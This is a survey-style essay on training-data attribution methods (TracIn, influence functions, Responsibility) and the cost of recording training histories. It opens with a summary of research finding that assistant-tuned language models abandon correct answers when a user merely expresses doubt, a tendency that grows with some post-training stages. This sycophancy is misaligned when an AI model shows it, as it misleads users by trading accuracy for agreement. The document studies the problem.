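Language models sometimes change a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, a tendency known as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for its origin in 13 checkpoints from five families of models, including OLMo-2. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and at least one version trained further as an assistant. The answer changes because the prompt changes while the weights stay fixed, so these reversals are not class changes over training.

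The study is still relevant because it separates how far a suggestion moves a model from how far the model would have to move to change its answer. For a multiple-choice question, the "gap" is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one. The "push" is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on a base model with a gap of 1, and a push of 3 on an assistant with a gap of 5. The suggestion moves the assistant more, but only the base model can switch.

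Further training increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, so Yao and colleagues sorted the questions by lead and compared checkpoints where the leads were equal. For suggestions in the prompt, the base models already gave different sources different weight, for example by responding more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each model family and dataset, and a base model and its finished assistant agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. This fits an earlier result. Yao and colleagues report that *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found an internal direction for sycophancy very early in OLMo-3's training.

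The result was different in conversations where the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every assistant abandoned them more often than its base model did at the same lead. On the questions with the smallest leads, the finished assistants abandoned more than half of their correct answers. In the Tülu-3 family, this tendency was strongest after training on example answers, and later training on human preferences reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues read only the letter of each answer and tested models of seven to eight billion weights, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

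Class changes over training need the same correction. Training may move the predictions a great deal during a period but change few classes because the margins were large. An analyst comparing the effect of training data at two checkpoints should use inputs with similar margins or directly measure how much the margin moves.

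## Direct comparisons with explanations of the final model

Only a few experiments have compared explanations drawn from training with explanations of the finished network. The most direct one tests a method called Responsibility, and most of the others test TracIn. None of them tracks how the predicted class changes during training.

### The example that changed a weight most

Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022), in *Responsibility*, explain a prediction by showing one training example. Their method has four steps:

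1. After each batch, measure how far each weight moved, ignoring the direction: |w′ − w|.
2. Keep a running total for every pair of a weight and a training example, and add the movement to the totals of the examples in that batch.
3. After training, find the example with the largest total for each weight.
4. For a new input, find the most active weight, meaning the one with the largest output for that input, and show its example.

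The main experiments used batches of one, so each movement belonged to a single example. The totals cover all of training but don't record when each movement happened. Because they ignore direction, an example that raises a weight and later lowers it by the same amount is credited with both movements, even though they cancel out. The last step also uses a single weight instead of the margin between two classes, so the example it selects may have had little effect on the prediction.

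In one test on pictures of clothing, the network mistook seven pullovers for coats, and the method identified the same training image as most responsible for six of those errors. Khadivpour and colleagues think such patterns could reveal where a model fails. But the repeated image may also mean that the method describes one heavily used weight and gives little information about the individual pullover.

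To compare explanations, Khadivpour and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the first one had classified an input correctly. The second network saw the input together with the example that a given method had selected. If an explanation contains useful information about the first network, it should make the second more accurate:

| Explanation | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on film reviews |
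|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.641 | 0.747 |
| Influence functions | 0.612 | not tested |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.582 | 0.626 |
| None | 0.586 | 0.686 |

On CIFAR-10, guessing would score about 0.5, and Responsibility has a small lead. The nearest neighbour always came from the predicted class, so knowing that class can't by itself explain the lead. Repetition might explain it, because if the same training image accompanies many similar mistakes, the second network could learn to associate that image with mistakes without comparing it with the input. Khadivpour and colleagues also give only one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs.

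The film-review result is weaker than it looks. The first network was right 73.3% of the time, so a second network that always answered "right" would have the same accuracy. With Responsibility, the second network recognised 97.4% of the correct predictions, but only 76.2% of its "right" answers were correct. These figures imply that it answered "right" almost every time.

### A study with 300 people

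Khadivpour and colleagues also asked 300 online workers to guess the predictions of a network that sorted photographs into birds, cats, dogs, aircraft and cars. Each worker saw explanations from two randomly chosen methods side by side. For the first five photographs, the workers saw both the correct class and the network's prediction. For the next five, they had to guess the prediction. The network had misclassified half of the photographs.

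The six methods included LIME and SHAP, which, like Grad-CAM, estimate which parts of a photograph mattered. The accuracy figures below average over all the pairs that included a method:

| Method | Accuracy of guesses | Workers who found it the more understandable of their two |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 64.8% | 50 |
| Responsibility | 62.6% | 59 |
| LIME | 56.2% | 50 |
| SHAP | 55.4% | 36 |
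| Grad-CAM | 54.8% | 59 |
| Influence functions | 50.2% | 46 |

Responsibility and the nearest neighbour both had significantly higher accuracy than influence functions, and no other differences in accuracy were significant. Responsibility was therefore not significantly more accurate than a picture chosen by comparing pixels, which requires no knowledge of the training process.

The design makes even these differences hard to interpret. Since every worker saw two methods, a correct guess credited to Responsibility may have come from the other explanation on the screen. The example-based methods also reveal the answer in a way that heatmaps don't. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the nearest neighbour is a picture of a dog, and a worker can name what it shows. Influence functions usually produced examples of the predicted class too, according to Khadivpour and colleagues, but workers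 seemed to have trouble relating those examples to the photograph.

Half of the predictions were correct, so a worker who ignored the explanations and named the animal or vehicle in the photograph would score about 50%. Workers shown explanations from the heatmap methods scored only slightly higher.

Khadivpour and colleagues tried to separate the two methods by counting, for each method, only the workers who preferred it. Accuracy was then 83.6% for Responsibility, 81.5% for the nearest neighbour, and between 42.7% and 53.3% for the other methods. However, workers stated their preference after guessing, and those who had noticed that the example showed the predicted class had a good reason to prefer the method that produced it.

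The paper's counts don't all agree either. Five guesses from each of 300 workers make 1,500, but the paper reports 3,000 predictions. Fifteen pairs of methods with 20 workers each would mean that 100 workers saw each method, but elsewhere the paper gives 75. These discrepancies make the significance tests harder to trust, though they don't show that the accuracies are wrong.

*Explainability via Responsibility* (Khadivpour and Guzdial, 2020) tested an earlier version of the method but did not compare it with explanations of the final model. The paper applied the method to a program that helps people design Super Mario levels, and checked whether the level the method selected resembled the program's next additions more than random levels did. The selected level was the closer match in 79% of 38 cases for one set of design programs and 67% of 46 cases for another.

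### Finding wrong labels

Garima and colleagues compared TracIn with influence functions and representer points. The representer method retrains a network's last layer and then expresses each class score as a weighted sum over the training examples. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the method found as many wrong labels as influence functions.

Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the wrong class to which a trained network gave the highest probability. They ranked the training images by self-influence, which is an image's influence on its own loss. TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the first fifth of the ranking. The other two methods placed less than 50% there, and a random order would have placed 20%. All three methods used only the network's last layer.

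This is a large advantage, but the test doesn't measure how one example affects another. When the training example and the tracked input are the same, TracIn's checkpoint formula becomes:

TracInCP(z, z) = Σ ηᵢ ‖∇ℓ(z, θᵢ)‖²

TracIn's score for an example's influence on itself is a sum of squared gradient sizes. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) makes the same point about TracIn and influence functions, although influence functions also weight the gradient by the inverse Hessian. An example scores highly if its gradient is still large at the saved checkpoints, which usually means the network has not yet learned its label. A method could be good at finding such examples and still fail to identify which other images moved a truck's prediction from "car" to "truck".

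The formula also suggests why earlier checkpoints helped. By the end of training, the CIFAR-10 network fitted 99.6% of its labels, so it must have memorised at least 96% of the wrong ones, and their gradients had probably become small. Different checkpoints also found different mislabelled images, with more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because TracIn also did best on handwritten digits, where the network fitted only 89.9% of the labels, about the share that were correct. The influence functions in that test relied on a rough approximation of the inverse Hessian, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The test also included the version of TracIn that follows every training step, which found wrong labels only slightly faster than the checkpoint version.

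Later tests gave less consistent results:

- *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) compared TracIn with a score that needs no trained network at all. With 20% of the labels wrong, TracIn did better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures. The suggested reason is that TracIn's first checkpoint came from epoch 20, when the network had already memorised some of the wrong labels in the easier set.
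- Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, rated methods on several tasks as similar to random, better than random or much better. For finding wrong labels with neural networks, TracIn with several checkpoints got the same middle rating as its one-checkpoint version and most forms of influence functions. TRAK, which can average over several separately trained networks, got the top rating. These three grades are too coarse to rule out a modest benefit from extra checkpoints.
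- *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) removed training examples from recommender systems to test whether they had mattered. TracIn was generally worse than a new version of representer points on one type of model and much better on another.

The recommender result is the most informative for judging training histories. In the type of model where TracIn did much better, its formula at any single checkpoint was the same as the representer formula. TracIn differed mainly in summing scores from many checkpoints, so the extra checkpoints probably caused the improvement. But they may have helped by averaging out noise, without showing anything about when an example had its effect.

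The poisoning tests by Karthikeyan and Søgaard, which favoured TracIn, also averaged scores over many training runs. The checkpoint methods, however, had no consistent advantage over TRAK in Eichin and colleagues' retraining test.

Methods may also disagree because they measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues used a simple classifier of clothing pictures to compare the effect of one extra training step on an example with the effect of giving it slightly more weight and training to the new optimum. The two resulting rankings of examples were almost uncorrelated. The inverse Hessian was accurate for this classifier, so a poor approximation does not explain the disagreement. Comparisons between TracIn and influence functions therefore partly reflect their different definitions of influence.

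### The missing experiment

No known study runs the whole class-change procedure and tests the result against an explanation of the finished model. The existing methods can supply the pieces. An experimenter could train a small image classifier and record the margins of 100 test photographs at every step. For each photograph, the experimenter would then make six lists of training images:

| How to choose the images | What the list uses |
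|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the margin around the last class change | training history, including the time of the change |
| Largest contributions to the same margin over the whole run | training history |
| Largest estimated influence on the same margin at the end | finished network |
| Smallest set predicted to reverse the final class | finished network |
| Nearest neighbours in the finished network | finished network |
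| Random images from the same classes | neither |

The search for the smallest set comes from Yang and colleagues and is the natural comparison because it directly targets the predicted class. All six lists should be the same length as the set it finds, since removing more images usually has a larger effect.

The experimenter would then retrain the network without the images on each list, replacing them with random ones so that the batches keep their size and order. Some runs should keep the original seed, to explain that particular run, and others should use new seeds. With five runs per list, this takes 3,000 training runs. If each took five minutes, the whole set would take about ten days on one processor.

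The comparison should measure both whether the last class change moves or disappears and whether the final class is different. The history-based list could do better on the first measure but worse on the second, in which case it would explain how the prediction arose without identifying the data that the finished network depends on. Comparing the first two lists would show whether the time of the class change adds anything to an ordinary sum over training.

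*MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses part of this design for language models learning arithmetic. The models are trained on single operations and on problems where multiplication comes before addition, then tested on problems where addition comes first. The study retrains without subsets of the data to check influence scores from the full run and from short windows of training.

A better user study would show each person only one method. People would see explanations for some photographs and then predict the network's answers for others shown without explanations, so that the example images couldn't give away the answer. A control group should see the network's predictions for the first set of photographs, but no explanations.

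### Do the final weights make the history redundant?

A sceptic could object that no experiment is needed, because a prediction depends only on the input and the network's weights. If two training runs end with identical weights, the networks give identical answers to every input, even if the truck's class changed three times in one run and never in the other. On this view, training history affects a prediction only through the final weights, so everything that produces the prediction is present in the finished network.

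The argument is sound if the question is how the network computes its answer, but the weights don't contain the answer to every question about the prediction. In the five-step example, one of the classifier's training examples was a cat at (1, 0). A dog at (−1, 0) would have produced exactly the same updates, because reversing both the label and the input leaves the gradient unchanged. If the training set had contained both but training had used only one, no analysis of the final weights could show which one was used. The checkpoints would also be identical, so the analyst would need the record of which examples were in each batch.

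In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between how much an example contributed to the model, which someone who can repeat training can study, and how sensitive the finished model is to that example, which someone with only the model and the data can study. They measure sensitivity by training the finished model further with and without the example, averaging the results over many random orders of the data, and comparing the outputs.

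In the experiments, simple gradient comparisons matched this measure well at first on some tabular datasets, but less well as the extra training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched it as closely as the simple methods did at their best. Both did much worse on CIFAR-10 and on sentences from film reviews. Current methods are therefore often inaccurate even for questions about the finished model.

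Another reply is that different histories can lead to similar behaviour, which can be misleading. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, from November 2026, tests this with small transformers that learned addition with remainders. It treats two checkpoints as being in the same training state if they respond alike when training continues under a disturbance, in this case tripling the weight decay for 200 steps. Each checkpoint was disturbed three times, alongside undisturbed copies that received the same batches.

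The responses were most repeatable after 500 steps, when differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variation and random differences between repeats accounted for the rest. The checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000. The study then tried to match checkpoints from separate runs using 15 measurements of their weights, internal representations and gradients. These seemed to improve the matches by 16% compared with using only the size of the weights and the losses, but the improvement was at least as large in 30% of the control trials, which shuffled the extra information between runs.

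Even if two networks look alike on many measurements, we therefore can't conclude that they will react alike to more training. This is a good reason not to infer a shared history from similar behaviour. But it doesn't refute the sceptic, because each repeat started from the saved weights and optimiser state and needed no earlier history. The experiment also covered only one small task and one kind of disturbance.

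The most practical reply is that a model's training history can help researchers understand what is in its final weights. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, makes this case in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Saphra compares the study of networks to evolutionary biology, where some features of an organism make sense only as leftovers from its past. Like Chen and colleagues, Saphra warns that switching off part of a finished model can mislead researchers, because the part may just interact strongly with others. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time in training.

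But timing alone can't answer the question. The case Saphra cites against neurons that respond to a single class rests on experiments that prevented those neurons from forming. Saphra also accepts that some early events in training don't matter even though researchers expect them to.

In their position paper, Biderman, Saphra and colleagues set a more ambitious goal, a science of training that should let developers predict a model's properties, correct a run that is going wrong and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. As evidence that this is possible, they cite work in which a model's early checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it would finally memorise. They also answer the objection that post-training fixes are enough as long as models keep improving, arguing that such fixes can work but that without a theory no one can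 tell when they will fail.

This is a strong argument for studying training, but it gives only limited support to tracing one photograph through one run. Biderman and colleagues want findings that hold across random seeds, and the point in training when a predicted class changes varies a lot with the seed. They acknowledge that explaining a model's answer to a particular input is useful for product assurance and legal compliance. Tracing how a prediction changed during training is probably closer to that kind of work than to the general theory they want.

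### What a training history costs

Keeping every update slows training and can take a lot of storage. It added 453% to the training time of Pfahler and Morik's image classifier. Their protein classifier was much smaller, at 7.1 megabytes, and its training time rose by only 54%. But it trained for 278,500 steps, so its updates filled 1.9 terabytes and each explanation took 66 minutes. Explaining many predictions together would take less time per prediction, because the computer would have to read the updates only once.

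Responsibility does not store the updates, but it needs a total for every pair of a weight and a training example. A small digit classifier with 61,706 weights and 60,000 training images would need 3.7 billion totals.

Recording only the class scores takes far fewer resources. Following ten images through all 11,685 steps of Pfahler and Morik's image classifier would produce less than 5 megabytes of scores. If computing gradients takes twice as much computation as making predictions, running those images alongside each batch of 128 would add about 3% to the computation. The analyst would have to choose the images before training, though, and people usually dispute a prediction long afterwards. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps would let the analyst choose them later, but would take about 30 gigabytes of storage. The analyst could then find most class changes to within 50 steps and replay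 the training between those checkpoints, provided that the training software can reproduce it exactly.

Ranking the training examples requires further computation. The checkpoint version of TracIn needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint it uses, so using ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much computation as using one. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that this version is generally slower than the step-by-step version, although the work can be split across many processors. Other methods also track how an example's effect on the model changes later training steps. According to *MathaMAGICal*, calculating this exactly over thousands of steps produces numbers too large for the computer to represent. Adjusting the calculation keeps the scores finite, but researchers still have to retrain the model to find out whether the scores are right.

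Explanations of the finished model can also take a lot of computation. One way of computing influence functions was too slow for Wei and colleagues to use on CIFAR-10, and another ran out of memory on a language model. But these methods work on models that other people have trained, when the training data is available. Most people who download a model don't receive its checkpoints and can't recover them from the finished weights.

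For a developer who has checkpoints, their value depends on the purpose. Rabanser and colleagues needed only 25 to 50 checkpoints to identify unreliable predictions better than the finished network's confidence did. Naming the training examples behind a class change takes far more resources, and no one has yet measured whether the resulting list is better than one from the finished model.
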